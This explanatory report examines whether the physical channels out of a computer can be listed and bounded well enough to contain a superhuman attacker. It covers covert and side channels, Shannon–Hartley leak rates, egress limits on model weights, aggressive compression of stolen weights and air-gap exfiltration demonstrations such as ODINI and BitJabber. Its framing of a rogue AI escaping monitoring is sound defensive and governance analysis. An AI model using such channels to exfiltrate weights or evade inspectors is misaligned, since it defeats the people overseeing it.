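# The physically bounded attack surface as an answer to superhuman hacker arguments

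## The argument and the claim it answers

The bounded-surface argument is a reply to a common claim in writing about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) that an attacker far more intelligent than any human could break into any complex computer system, partly by methods no defender has thought of. A computer is a physical object. It interacts with the rest of the world through its network cable, its power supply, the time it takes to answer, the radio noise it gives off and some number of other paths, and engineers can measure and restrict each of these. If the list of paths is finite and the defender controls every path on it, the defender does not have to foresee the attacker's methods, because any attack still has to get in, or get the data out, by one of those paths.

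Most of the people on both sides write about AI, but both arguments would also apply to very clever human attackers.

### Terms

The vocabulary comes from security engineering, and a house can illustrate most of it. The *attack surface* of a system is everything about it that an attacker can influence or observe. For a house, that includes the doors, the windows, the letterbox and whatever a passer-by can see through the curtains. A *channel* is any physical path by which influence or information enters or leaves the system, such as a party wall that carries the neighbours' music. A *permitted interface* is a channel that the owner leaves open on purpose because the system needs it, such as the letterbox.

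A *side channel* is an unintended signal that reveals what a system is doing. For example, an electricity meter on an outside wall that barely moves for two weeks suggests that the family is on holiday. Computers leak information in a similar way through their timing, power use and radio noise. A *covert channel* is an unintended path that something inside the system deliberately uses to send data out, as a lodger might move a flowerpot on the windowsill to signal to an accomplice in the street. This difference in intent matters in practice because a deliberate sender can make a signal far clearer than an accidental leak would be.

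A *fault attack* makes hardware compute or store something wrongly. Thumping a vending machine until it drops a can without payment is a fault attack. A *threat model* is a statement of what the defender assumes an attacker can do. A manufacturer's promise that a bicycle lock will resist bolt cutters does not cover angle grinders. Every security claim depends on a threat model, even if nobody has written it down.

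### The superhuman hacker argument

In its simplest form the superhuman hacker argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Past attacks broke assumptions that defenders did not know they had.
2. A smarter attacker finds more of these assumptions.
3. So no complex system is safe from a sufficiently intelligent attacker.

Rowhammer, a fault attack on computer memory, is a good example for the claim about past attacks. Memory chips store each bit as a small electric charge, and the rows of cells sit so close together that a program which rapidly and repeatedly accesses the same rows can disturb the charge in a neighbouring row and flip bits there without ever writing to it. People who wrote software for these chips had assumed that memory changes only when something writes to it, which seemed so basic that hardly anyone thought to state it.

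Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist who writes on AI safety, treats Rowhammer as a failure between layers. Engineers design a chip with a stack of models, in which digital logic rests on a physical layout, which rests on electrodynamics and the properties of materials. Today's chips isolate these layers fairly well. But he thinks how accurate the models need to be depends on the adversary. Weak models often suffice against a typical human, but a powerful AI would look for places where the chip behaves differently from what the models predict.

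Ian Klatzco goes further and suspects that an AI could exploit physical side channels "until we completely solve physics". He expects software to leak where it meets the physical world even after programmers have fixed its memory bugs and specified its behaviour mathematically. If he is right, the premise of the bounded-surface argument is false, because defenders could never list every attack path. He presents this as a conjecture, however, and asks physicists and biologists for comments.

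A much-discussed phrase about Rowhammer comes from a 2022 thread on LessWrong, a forum whose topics include AI risk. Andrew Critch's *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022) imagines a global "AI immune system" in which the whole internet becomes "way more secure" and a distributed network of electromagnetic pulse emitters physically shuts down any equipment that appears to be running rogue AI. A commenter told Critch to define "way more secure" and asked whether he meant that superhuman AIs had rewritten the systems to be "formally unhackable even taking into account hardware vulnerabilities like Rowhammer".

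The commenter was Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and a leading proponent of the view that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. The thread identifies him well enough, since the commenter recalls having said "burn all GPUs", Yudkowsky's phrase from an essay that Critch quotes, and a reply paraphrases the comment under the name Eliezer.

In the original comment the phrase is a question, though on its own it sounds like a conclusion that hardware flaws put formal security out of reach. Yudkowsky then moves on from hardware and asks who would run the emitters and what would happen to countries that refused to have their computers monitored. He was complaining about vagueness, and he named Rowhammer as something a serious definition of "secure" would have to cover. That demand is fair, but it is much weaker than the superhuman hacker argument.

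The historical evidence in that argument is solid, but the step from it to the conclusion is much weaker. A smarter attacker may well find more hidden assumptions, but it does not follow that there is always another one to find, or that the attacker can exploit it from outside. Further down the thread under *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, a participant who otherwise argued the hacker's side granted that with some work one could build a perfect tic-tac-toe player that nobody could hack without physically tampering with it. The argument therefore depends heavily on the word "complex", and on whether complexity itself is the danger or only tends to accompany it.

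### The bounded-surface argument

In the *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* thread, a reader called anonymousaisafety replied to just the hardware point, arguing that Rowhammer and related attacks work only when many conditions hold. The attacker has to know the exact hardware and software. The target normally has to run the attacker's code and give it uninterrupted time. The target must also lack redundancy, such as three separate computers that compare their states and vote. A designer can therefore prevent these attacks by removing the conditions they need.

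Stated generally, the argument has five premises:

1. Attacks need a physical channel.
2. The channels are finite in number.
3. A defender can limit or shield each of them.
4. Shielding them one by one secures the whole.
5. The system stays useful afterwards.

This argument is a reconstruction, since its supporters each argue for parts of it, and its premises vary widely in strength. The premise that attacks need a channel is about as secure as anything in physics, because influence can't cross a boundary without something to carry it. The premise that the number of channels is finite is harder to defend. A room has a countable number of cables, but radio and sound each cover a continuous range of frequencies, so the defender has to count kinds of channel and then use a formula from information theory to bound how much each kind can carry. Limiting a channel is also much easier than closing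 it, since engineers can weaken a radio signal enormously without bringing it to zero.

A good attacker would probably target the premise that shielding each channel separately protects the whole computer, because one physical effect can turn into another. If a processor's power use changes how fast it answers, a secret that the defender had confined to the power line leaks through the response time, a channel that looked harmless. This report calls this *conversion*. The usefulness premise is needed because a computer with its power cut and its case sunk in concrete satisfies the other four.

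People who make this reply accept most of the superhuman hacker argument. They agree that defenders hold assumptions they are unaware of, and that a smarter attacker would find more of them. They dispute that this leads to a successful break-in, because an attack nobody imagined may still have to use a route the defender knows about. The attacker can then succeed only through a route missing from the defender's list or one the owner had to leave open.

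### Who holds it, and how strongly

The earliest and boldest version comes from anonymousaisafety, a commenter on *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*. The commenter says engineers can already build systems that are effectively "not able to be hacked", without help from superhuman AI. Such a system avoids general-purpose hardware, has code that nobody can modify, cannot execute code from outside, tolerates hardware faults through redundancy, and has very little input and output. The example given is a satellite's computer. These are sensible engineering reasons, but the commenter is anonymous and gives no measurements. The claim also covers only machines that do one fixed job. The commenter agrees that consumer systems are vulnerable, because their owners want a fast internet connection more than they want stability.

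Michael Vermeer and Chad Heitzenrater of RAND, an American policy research organisation, make a weaker claim about a much stronger adversary. In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable Against an Artificial Superintelligent Agent?* (2025), their summary of a RAND report with the same title, they hypothesise that reliable safeguards against an AI far beyond human intellect are sensible and feasible. They say explicitly that they are not claiming perfect defence is possible. They hope the attacker will have to use more time, computing power or energy and run a greater risk of detection, which would give the human defenders time to respond.

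The method is ordinary security engineering. It begins with *primitives*, building blocks that rest on mathematics or physics. Protocols define how the primitives interact, practices keep the protocols usable by real people, and a threat model sets out what the attacker can do. Vermeer and Heitzenrater treat superintelligence as one more threat model, extreme but bounded. They look for primitives in three areas where they think even a superintelligence faces limits: computational complexity, information theory and the manipulation of the physical world. They also treat humans as a side channel, which they consider uncertain for the attacker.

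That is more a research programme than a result, and RAND presents it that way. *Planning and Preparedness*, a RAND page about its work on advanced AI, lists as an open question "what practical safeguards, if any, could constrain a superintelligent system?" The "if any" allows that there may be none, so the page does not support citing RAND as having shown that containment works.

The plainest statement that the channels are finite comes from MIRI, the institute Yudkowsky co-founded. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses*, which MIRI's Technical Governance Team published in May 2026, says the number of independent channels is "finite and can be covered comprehensively". The author calls this a strong claim, asks for adversarial feedback on the list of channels, and bases the conclusions on a three-week research sprint.

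The argument concerns an international agreement on AI in which one party owns a data centre and another installs devices on its cables to check what the chips are doing. The owner might try to smuggle data around those devices, perhaps with transmitters hidden inside the servers. The owner is a state with excellent engineers, and MIRI's author assumes little about its abilities except that it must obey the laws of physics.

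Two other assumptions make the defender's job much easier. The cheating party loses if the inspectors catch it even once, so every extra layer of detection helps the defender. The defence can also tolerate leaks of a few kilobits per second, because the forbidden uses of the chips need far more than that. Neither assumption fits a superhuman hacker who wants a password and does not mind if somebody finds out afterwards. The post is good evidence that serious people think the list can be finished, but weaker evidence that finishing it would stop the attacker in the superhuman hacker argument.

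### Alice, Bob and AIvan

Vermeer and Heitzenrater illustrate their position with a story in which Alice and Bob, the stock characters of cryptography, exchange a message that an AI adversary named AIvan wants to intercept. AIvan's assumed abilities grow step by step, from discovering stored keys to inventing new physics, and the defenders respond by adding layers of defense. They move their keys offline and use Faraday shielding, a conductive enclosure that blocks radio signals. They adopt post-quantum algorithms, which rest on problems that cryptographers believe even a quantum computer could not solve in any reasonable time. Finally, they fall back on a one-time pad.

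The one-time pad is the odd one out among these layers, because the secrecy it gives does not depend on how intelligent the attacker is. Alice and Bob share in advance a string of truly random bits, K, as long as the message M, and they use it only once. Alice sends

C = M ⊕ K,

where ⊕ means adding bit by bit without carrying, so that 1 ⊕ 1 = 0. AIvan intercepts C. For every possible message of that length there is exactly one key that would have produced C, namely M ⊕ C, and all keys were equally likely. Hence, for any message m and any intercepted text c,

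P(M = m | C = c) = P(M = m).

By intercepting C, AIvan learns only the length of the message M. Faster computers and better mathematics do not help, since C on its own holds no further information about M.

However, Alice and Bob now have to deliver the pad, guard it at both ends, and at some point read the message on a physical machine. An intelligent AIvan gives up on the ciphertext and attacks the machine, the courier or Alice herself.

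*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, an Effective Altruism Forum commentary on the RAND report, argues that most of the proposed safeguards have already been beaten. Stuxnet, a computer worm, crossed an *air gap*, the absence of any network connection between a system and the outside. Manipulating people can defeat Faraday cages and cryptography. Bandwidth limits may not help if the attacker needs very little bandwidth.

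The same commentary quotes lines from the report that are bolder than anything in the authors' summary. According to the report, many existing safeguards against people "might be sufficient to also keep out an arbitrarily intelligent AI agent", and defenders can reduce AIvan to a "vanishingly small chance of success" by having several humans in series guard a secret such as a password. The commentary's author is not sure this is true but would be excited if it were.

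The objection is strong against that optimism about existing safeguards but weaker against the idea of a finite list. Stuxnet could travel on removable drives, which people carried across the air gap and plugged in. This required no new physics, and any competent list of channels would have included removable drives. The failure was leaving that path open, which is evidence about how people run systems and how hard it is to close a path that somebody needs.

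### Three goals

The story is easier than the general case because AIvan wants only to read a message. The one-time pad does not stop AIvan from cutting the line, or from flipping bits of C on the way, which flips the same bits in the message Bob reads. Security textbooks distinguish confidentiality, integrity and availability. For a machine under attack, these roughly mean keeping secrets in, keeping an attacker's commands out and keeping the system running. People on both sides of this dispute tend to slide from one to another.

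How well a secret can be kept in depends on both the rate of the leak and the size of the secret. MIRI's author calculates that copying out the raw weights of a 70-billion-parameter AI model, at one byte per parameter, would take over three years at 5 kilobits per second. A 256-bit encryption key would leak at the same rate in about a twentieth of a second, so a limit that protects the weights would not protect the key.

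A limit on the data rate helps even less with keeping commands out, because the instruction that opens a valve may be only a few bytes long. Keeping them out depends on which inputs the attacker controls and what the system does with them. Stuxnet, for example, sabotaged industrial machinery and could do so without sending any secrets back across the air gap.

Keeping a system running can conflict with protecting its secrets and with stopping it from obeying hostile commands. A computer that shuts itself down at the first sign of trouble achieves the last two, but it also does what an attacker who wanted it off was trying to do. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, anonymousaisafety lists as one of Rowhammer's weaknesses that flipping bits semi-randomly will, in the overwhelming majority of cases, just crash the target. A crash is a failure for a thief who is after a key. But the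 thread began with Critch's immune system, whose computers have to notice a rogue AI and act in time, so crashing them would help the rogue AI.

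## Counting the physical channels and bounding what they carry

Computer scientists have been trying to list every way information can leave a computer since at least 1973, when Butler Lampson's *A Note on the Confinement Problem* described a customer who runs someone else's program on private data. The program might do its job perfectly and also pass the data to the program's owner. Lampson called the task of preventing this the *confinement problem*. A leak usually leaves no sign, while wrong answers at least give the customer evidence for a refund.

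Some of the leaks Lampson lists are obvious, such as writing the data to a file that the owner reads later. Others are less obvious. If the owner gets a copy of the customer's bill, the program can hide information in the amount. A bill for anything up to £999.99 has 100,000 possible values, which is enough for about 16 bits. The program can also alternate between heavy calculation and heavy disk use, so that other programs on the same machine slow down and speed up in a pattern. That signal would be faint and noisy, but Lampson pointed out that a suitable code will get a message through reliably as long as the effect is not zero.

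In "A Note on the Confinement Problem" (1973), Butler Lampson wrote that the number of channels through an operating system was "surprisingly large, but certainly not infinite". He added that there was probably no rigorous way to identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity, and his own list contained only the ones he could think of. The field's founding paper therefore supports the claim that the channels are finite, but also contains the best-known doubt that anyone can list them all.

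Lampson's full solution was for the customer to dictate everything the program fed into such channels, including the bill. A purchase order works in the same way. Enforcing this could be inefficient, because the operating system might have to slow programs down or generate pointless disk activity to hide the real pattern. A customer who could accept some leakage could limit the capacity of the covert channels instead, which is more efficient and is what engineers have mostly done.

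### How fast is too fast

The US Department of Defense (1985) put numbers on acceptable leakage in its *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, known as the Orange Book. The standard covered computers that held material at several levels of secrecy, where a hostile program might pass top-secret data to a user without clearance. It classed covert channels of more than 100 bits per second as "high" and considered those below 1 bit per second acceptable in most applications. Where possible, systems were also supposed to be able to log the use of any channel that might exceed one bit in ten seconds.

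The first two figures were based on terminal speeds and cost, not on physics or the size of any particular secret. Many computer terminals of the time ran at about 100 bits per second, and the Department of Defense thought it inappropriate to call a computer secure if it could leak data as fast as an ordinary terminal could print. The 1-bit limit allowed for slow channels that were so deeply built into these systems that removing them would have been very expensive. Slowing a channel down often slowed the computer for its legitimate users too.

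Moskowitz and Kang's *Covert Channels* (1994) gives an example of how severe this trade-off can be. A database applies an update only if every user who holds a copy votes for it, so a hostile program with access to secrets can signal to an accomplice by voting no. The system can obscure the signal by adding random refusals. If each of fifteen users refuses 20% of the time, the leak falls from one bit per attempt to about 0.03 bits, but an honest update now needs about 28 attempts on average. At a 35% refusal rate, it needs about 640 attempts. The paper also describes a device called the pump, which randomises the timing of acknowledgements with little loss of speed. Still, it concludes that covert channels can never be totally eliminated from practical high-security systems.

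### Seven channels

MIRI's post on untrusted data centres applies Lampson's approach to the physical boundary around a group of server racks. Leaving aside the permitted network cables, which the inspectors monitor, its author lists seven channels:

1. electromagnetic signals, through the air or through solids such as optical fibre
2. sound in air
3. sound in solids
4. sound in cooling water
5. electrical signals in power lines
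6. electrical signals in cooling water
7. physical access, such as somebody carrying a flash drive in and out

The list is short because its entries are broad. The first covers almost the whole electromagnetic spectrum, including visible light, and the last covers nearly anything a person could do with their hands.

At this level of generality, the list of channels is probably short, because two of the four known fundamental forces have no effect beyond the scale of an atomic nucleus. That leaves electromagnetism, gravity and moving matter, which includes sound, electric current and a person carrying a flash drive. To add an eighth entry of a completely new kind, an attacker would need new physics, or at least physics that nobody had thought to apply to a server rack.

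The boundary also makes MIRI's task easier than Lampson's. He was trying to separate programs that share one machine, where almost anything they share can become a channel. At the edge of a rack, signalling through disk activity matters only if it changes something that crosses the edge. But the network cable has to stay open, and activity inside the machine can affect the timing of its traffic. MIRI therefore counts covert signals within the monitored fibre as part of the problem.

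The author also mentions magnetic, thermal, radioactive and gravitational-wave channels, but proposes no defences against them because their low frequencies make them slow. "Covered comprehensively" therefore means only that defenders can deal with every channel that is fast enough to matter to an inspector who tolerates a few kilobits per second. An inspector guarding a smaller amount of information would need defences against slower channels too.

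### From frequencies to bits per second

Seven entries would be little reassurance if each could carry unlimited data, and radio alone contains infinitely many frequencies. Millen (1987) objected that some earlier models of information flow recorded only whether a leak existed, however small. He turned to information theory to measure the rate of a leak.

The formula that MIRI's author uses for this is the Shannon–Hartley theorem, which Claude Shannon, in *Communication in the Presence of Noise*, derived in 1949:

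C = B log₂(1 + SNR), where SNR = S/N.

- C is the channel capacity, in bits per second.
- B is the bandwidth, meaning the width in hertz of the range of frequencies the signal can use.
- S is the average power of the signal when it reaches the receiver.
- N is the average power of the noise in the same range of frequencies.
- SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio.

The logarithm to base 2 turns a number of distinguishable messages into a number of bits, so 8 messages are worth 3 bits. (The Department of Defense used "bandwidth" for the rate of a leak, and Moskowitz and Kang objected because bandwidth is only one of the things that determine it.)

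Shannon's geometric picture explains where the formula comes from. A signal with bandwidth B is completely described by 2B numbers per second, so a signal lasting T seconds is a point in a space with 2BT dimensions. Noise with power N moves the point, so the received point lies inside a small ball around the one that was sent, with a radius proportional to √N. The noise power adds to the signal power S, so every point that could be received lies inside a larger ball with a radius proportional to √(S + N).

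Two messages are distinguishable only if their small balls hardly overlap. The number of messages M is therefore at most about the volume of the big ball divided by the volume of a small one. Volume in 2BT dimensions grows as the radius to the power 2BT, which gives

M ≈ (√(S + N) / √N)^(2BT) = (1 + S/N)^(BT).

The number of bits sent is log₂ M = BT log₂(1 + S/N), and dividing by T gives the capacity, B log₂(1 + S/N). This is a sketch of the proof, but the full version gives the same formula. It also shows that, with long enough messages, some codes come arbitrarily close to the capacity with arbitrarily few errors.

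The formula has no term for the attacker's intelligence, which makes it useful to the bounded-surface argument. A cleverer attacker can design a better code and get closer to C, but can't exceed it. The attacker can also try to change S, B or N, for example by hiding a stronger transmitter or placing a more sensitive receiver nearby. Intelligence also helps against noise that follows a pattern, because a receiver that can predict the noise can subtract it, so MIRI's author wants any noise the defender adds to be unpredictable.

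Suppose a power cable lets through a band of 10 kHz and the signal is exactly as strong as the noise, so that SNR = 1. Then

C = 10,000 × log₂(2) = 10,000 bits per second.

If the signal is 100 times stronger than the noise, the capacity is about 66,600 bits per second, so a hundredfold increase in signal power raises the speed less than sevenfold. However, the capacities of separate channels add up, so a defender who limits each channel separately still has to work out the total. The group of racks in MIRI's example has 64 power cables, which at SNR = 1 could carry 640,000 bits per second between them.

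A second example runs the formula backwards. Suppose the defender wants to hold a radio band 1 GHz wide to 1 kilobit per second, which is one millionth of a bit per second for each hertz. The required ratio is

SNR = 2^(0.000001) − 1 ≈ 0.0000007.

Engineers usually give such ratios in decibels (dB), which are ten times the base-10 logarithm. This ratio is about −62 dB, so the noise has to be roughly 1.4 million times stronger than the signal.

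MIRI's author cites tests in which some existing shielded enclosures weakened radio signals by 100 dB, a factor of ten billion. That figure measures the reduction in signal, while the target is a ratio of signal to noise. An enclosure that good would meet the target if the signal without it would have been no more than 38 dB, or about 6,300 times, stronger than the noise. So the defender also needs to know how powerful a hidden transmitter could be.

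The infinite number of radio frequencies turns out to be less of a problem than it looks. When SNR is very small, log₂(1 + SNR) is approximately 1.44 × SNR. If the noise has a power of N₀ in every hertz, then N = N₀B, and the bandwidth cancels out:

C ≈ 1.44 × B × S/(N₀B) = 1.44 × S/N₀.

An attacker whose signal is already buried in noise gains almost nothing by spreading it over more frequencies, because a wider band also lets in more noise. Even with an infinite band, the capacity would stay finite, but it would be zero only if the signal power S were zero. Lampson had the same reservation about faint signals.

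### Large secrets and small ones

The table repeats the earlier comparison at the Orange Book's three rates, for a 70-billion-parameter model (560 billion bits at one byte per parameter) and a 256-bit key.

| Leak rate | 70-billion-parameter model | 256-bit key |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 bits per second | 3.5 years | 0.05 seconds |
| 100 bits per second | 177 years | 2.6 seconds |
| 1 bit per second | 17,700 years | 4 minutes 16 seconds |
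| 0.1 bits per second | 177,000 years | 43 minutes |

In theory, a rate limit protects model weights very well, and AI companies have started to rely on *egress limiting*, which restricts how much data can leave a data centre. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that if only 10 gigabytes leave, an adversary can't have stolen more than 10 gigabytes, whatever the method of attack. Anthropic introduced "preliminary" controls of this kind when it launched Claude Opus 4 in 2025. It expects the limits eventually to be low enough that an attacker who had broken into much of the rest of its systems would still struggle to get the weights out before somebody noticed.

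Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) go further in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft standard for resisting the most capable state attackers. They want hardware to enforce the cap, so that it holds even if every attempt at detection fails. They explicitly assume that the model is much larger than the outputs it needs to send, and say that the defender needs some other control if it isn't. The cap also inconveniences honest users, who must carry any transfer above it out on encrypted physical media. That puts some of the load on the physical-access channel.

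A thief may also have to move less data than the model's full size suggests. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, noticed that a thief can compress weights much more than a company that has to run them, because the thief can repair the damage with more training. They compressed Qwen2-1.5B, a small open model, from 16 bits per parameter to 1.15. After retraining on about 0.01% as much text as the original had seen, it scored 54.9% on a standard knowledge test, against 56.5% before compression. Random weights given the same retraining scored no better than chance, so the knowledge had survived in the compressed copy.

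At 1.15 bits per parameter, the 3.5 years in the table would shrink to about six months. Brown and colleagues suggest that Llama-3-70B might compress to 0.1 bits per parameter, which would cut the theft to 16 days. They based the 0.1-bit estimate on how closely the compressed weights match the originals and did not fully test how well the model would still perform. When they tested a 7-billion-parameter model, it lost 9 percentage points at 2.26 bits per parameter, although they gave it far less retraining. Sixteen days is probably too pessimistic, but a defender who bases the limit on the size of the raw file will set it too high.

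A key is random, so an attacker can't compress it, but it is short enough to leak quickly anyway. Even at the rate the Orange Book calls "acceptable", the whole key leaks in a few minutes. The slow channels that MIRI's author leaves out therefore matter here too. One published magnetic demonstration cited in the post reached 40 bits per second at 1.5 metres through a Faraday cage, a rate that would leak a 256-bit key in 6.4 seconds.

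*A Survey and Taxonomy Aimed at the Detection and Measurement of Covert Channels* distinguishes two kinds of system. A *fixed-source* system fails if it leaks a small, fixed amount of information. A superhuman hacker who wants a password is attacking a system of this kind. A *continuous-source* system fails only if it leaks at a high enough rate for long enough. A store of model weights is much closer to a continuous-source system, although even a slow leak would eventually compromise it.

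Capacity can be the wrong measure for short secrets because it is a long-run average. Moskowitz and Kang illustrate this with a channel whose first bit takes one clock tick to send and whose later bits each take twice as long as the one before. The rate falls to zero in the long run, so the channel has zero capacity, yet it delivers 4 bits without error in 15 ticks. A 256-bit key would take about 10⁷⁷ ticks, so the slowdown protects a long key but not a four-bit code. Another of their channels delivers 100 bits in the first tick and only noise afterwards, and its capacity is also zero.

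They proposed adding a *small message criterion*, which asks how many bits can leak, in how much time and with what accuracy. Accuracy matters because an attacker does not need the whole key. An attacker with 216 of the 256 bits can use a computer to try all of the about a trillion possibilities for the other 40. Time matters because the defender can replace the key. At 0.1 bits per second, a key that changes every ten minutes leaks only 60 bits before it expires, but replacing it does not help if the old key still unlocks messages the attacker has recorded.

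Engineers protect keys differently from weights. Thiergart and colleagues want AI chips to hold keys in a dedicated secure component that the host computer cannot read. A key's security then depends on whether anything connected to the building's data exit ever handles it, rather than on how fast data can leave.

MIRI intended its kilobit allowance for treaty inspectors. The same physics applies to a thief who needs to steal 256 bits only once, but the defender has to lower the limit by many orders of magnitude and can rely much less on deterrence.

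### Messages coming in

The Shannon–Hartley theorem applies in both directions, so a defender can limit incoming data as well as outgoing data. In the MIRI piece, the three-year figure covers moving a model's weights into a data centre as well as out of it. Limiting incoming data helps against an attacker who wants to smuggle in something large, but a harmful command can be very short.

*A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* (Gligor, 1993) describes an accounts department where a program prints cheques on signed paper and only trusted staff may tell it whom to pay. Somebody has hidden hostile code in the program. An outsider with no authority over payments uses a covert channel to send instructions to that code, and the company pays people it shouldn't. The attack leaks no secret information. If the hidden code already contains the name and the amount, the outsider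 needs to send only one bit to trigger the payment, so limiting the channel to one bit per second delays the fraud by just a second.

An attacker with no accomplice inside has to find an input that the system itself mishandles. A channel's capacity limits how quickly the attacker can try inputs, which gives some protection if the attacker needs billions of attempts but none if the first one works.

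A short incoming message can also undo the limits on outgoing data. The −62 dB in the radio example might depend on a jammer that makes noise, and a command to switch the jammer off would reduce N and immediately raise the capacity. Similarly, an attacker who gains control of the software that enforces a rate limit can raise the limit. A hardware cap is safer, provided that the hardware accepts no command to change it.

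## Shielding, filtering and air gaps

Governments have shielded their equipment against eavesdroppers for decades, so engineers have long been testing the premise that a defender can limit or shield each channel, though mostly on radio channels.

### Van Eck and TEMPEST

All electronic equipment produces electromagnetic, acoustic, thermal or optical signals, called *emanations*, just by working. A changing current in a wire makes a radio wave, so every cable is a weak transmitter.

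In 1985 the Dutch researcher Wim van Eck showed in public that someone in a van outside a building could point an aerial at a room and rebuild the picture from a screen inside on their own television. Screens of the time drew their picture line by line with a beam of electrons, and the signal that set the brightness of each dot also leaked out as radio. MIRI notes that intelligence agencies already knew this.

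Van Eck's attack was a side channel in the strict sense because he did not need to touch the computer or run anything on it. He could therefore read only what happened to be on the screen. In 1998 Markus Kuhn and Ross Anderson showed that a hostile program could control what the screen broadcast, which turned the leak into a covert channel.

TEMPEST is the codename that the US National Security Agency (NSA) gave to protection against such leaks. *TEMPEST-LoRa* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2025) traces it to concern at the NSA and NATO about how much radiation from computers was acceptable, so the aim was to limit the radiation rather than eliminate it. Many of the detailed requirements are secret. According to SANS, a security training organisation, certification is so expensive for private companies that it led to a cheaper and somewhat less secure standard called ZONE. NATO's rules also ban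 certain equipment from the area around sensitive computers.

### What a metal box does

A radio wave that hits metal drives currents in it, which reflect part of the wave and turn some of the rest into heat. Inside the metal, the field shrinks by the same fraction over each equal step of depth. The *skin depth*, δ, is the depth at which it has fallen to 1/e, or about 37%, of its strength at the surface:

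δ = √(ρ / (π f μ))

- ρ is the metal's electrical resistivity.
- f is the frequency of the wave.
- μ is the metal's magnetic permeability, which measures how strongly it responds to a magnetic field.

For mild steel, ρ is about 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ ohm-metres. At 800 MHz, if we ignore the steel's magnetism (which would only make δ smaller), the formula gives

δ = √(1.6 × 10⁻⁷ / (π × 8 × 10⁸ × 4π × 10⁻⁷)) ≈ 7 × 10⁻⁶ metres.

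The skin depth is 7 micrometres, about a tenth of the width of a human hair. Power is proportional to the square of the field, so each skin depth removes about 8.7 dB, which MIRI rounds to 9. A steel sheet one millimetre thick is about 140 skin depths and should absorb more than 1,200 dB, a factor of over 10¹²⁰. A megawatt transmitter at this frequency emits roughly 10³⁰ photons per second, so for practical purposes none would get through.

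The good enclosures that MIRI cites weaken radio signals by about 100 dB. Steel thinner than a sheet of printer paper would absorb that much, so the problem is the openings rather than the thickness of the wall. A small round hole lets little through if it is much narrower than the wavelength, which is 37 cm at 800 MHz. A long thin gap, such as a badly fitting door seam, can act as an aerial and leak even if it is only a hair wide. Engineers cover air vents with a honeycomb of narrow metal tubes, which air can pass through but long radio waves can't. Shorter waves, including light, fit through the tubes, so MIRI's design also sends air, water and cables through conduits with at least two right-angle bends.

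A metal wire through the wall is worse than a hole, because it can pick up a signal on one side and carry it to the other. AI racks need openings for a lot of cooling air, thick power cables and many optical links. MIRI's proposal therefore doesn't rely on 100 dB of shielding in practice, and adds jammers and radio sensors inside a cheaper box. An inspector can at least test the shielding directly by switching on a jammer inside the box and measuring the signal outside.

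### Slow magnetic fields

Metal boxes fail as shields at low frequencies, because f is in the denominator of the skin-depth formula and the skin depth therefore grows as the frequency falls. At 20 Hz the same calculation gives 4.5 cm for steel. At such low frequencies the steel's magnetism reduces this to a few millimetres, but that is still thicker than most enclosure walls.

Guri, Zadov and colleagues (2018), in *ODINI*, calculated that metal boxes with walls 0.5 to 3 mm thick weaken magnetic fields below 50 Hz by at most 5 dB. A compass, for example, still works inside a Faraday cage. They then ran their own program on a computer inside a cage and picked up the computer's magnetic signal with a sensor a metre away.

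MIRI's figures for this attack, 40 bits per second and 1.5 metres, are the maximum speed and the maximum distance, which were not reached together. At 40 bits per second the sensor had to be almost touching the computer, and at 20 cm between 20% and 30% of the bits were wrong. At one metre, the error tests worked only at 1 bit per second, with between zero and 20% of the bits wrong, depending on the computer. A 256-bit key would therefore take more than four minutes to leak at that distance, rather than the 6.4 seconds implied by MIRI's 40 bits per second. The sensor detected a large server from up to 1.5 metres away, although the paper also shows a short sequence from that server arriving at 5 bits per second.

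That shouldn't reassure a defender too much, because Guri and colleagues used very simple coding. For the same sensor, they calculated a Shannon–Hartley limit of 30 to 300 bits per second for desktops and servers. A superhuman attacker might get close to that limit, and even 30 bits per second would leak the key in under nine seconds.

These fields pass through the wall because their frequency is low, which also limits how fast they can carry data. MIRI cites purpose-built coils that sent 100 bits per second through a millimetre of aluminium, and an experiment in which a centimetre of copper completely blocked fields once their frequency reached 100 kHz. The field of a small source also falls with the cube of the distance, so doubling the distance to the receiver cuts it to an eighth.

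An ordinary metal box doesn't limit this magnetic channel, but other measures can. Guri and colleagues suggest keeping magnetic receivers away from sensitive machines, or masking the signal with a field hundreds of times stronger than the processor's. Special magnetic alloys also work, but shielded rooms made from them are expensive and weigh several tons.

### Signals across the air gap

Mordechai Guri of Ben-Gurion University has spent much of the past decade finding ways to get data out of air-gapped computers. *Mind The Gap* (Guri, 2024) surveys the results, and *SPECTER* (Choi, Jung and Yoon, 2026) adds a method that uses the power control of USB ports. The table gives a selection of these methods. Most rows list the maximum range and the maximum rate separately, so a signal at the greatest range would usually be much slower than the listed rate.

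| Channel | Demonstration | Greatest range or receiver | Highest rate | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | BitWhisper | adjacent computer | 8 bits per hour | Choi and colleagues |
| USB power | SPECTER | phone on the cable, or view of a mouse | 1 bit per second | Choi and colleagues |
| Magnetic field | ODINI | 1.5 m | 40 bits per second | Guri and colleagues |
| Sound | MOSQUITO | another computer's speakers | 166 bits per second | Choi and colleagues |
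| Light | status lights | hundreds of metres, by camera | hundreds of bits per second | Guri |
| Power line | PowerHammer | sensor on the wiring | 1,000 bits per second | Choi and colleagues |
| Radio | EMLoRa | 137 m | 14 bits per second | Sun and colleagues |
| Radio | TEMPEST-LoRa | 132 m | 21,600 bits per second | Sun and colleagues |
| Radio | BitJabber | over 8 m | 300,000 bits per second | MIRI |

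Even an ordinary metal case with holes in it provides some shielding. BitJabber reached over 8 metres from a computer with a glass panel but only about 3 metres from one in an ordinary metal case. It also sent 100,000 bits per second through 15 cm of concrete, so even a thick wall is not a shield unless it conducts electricity.

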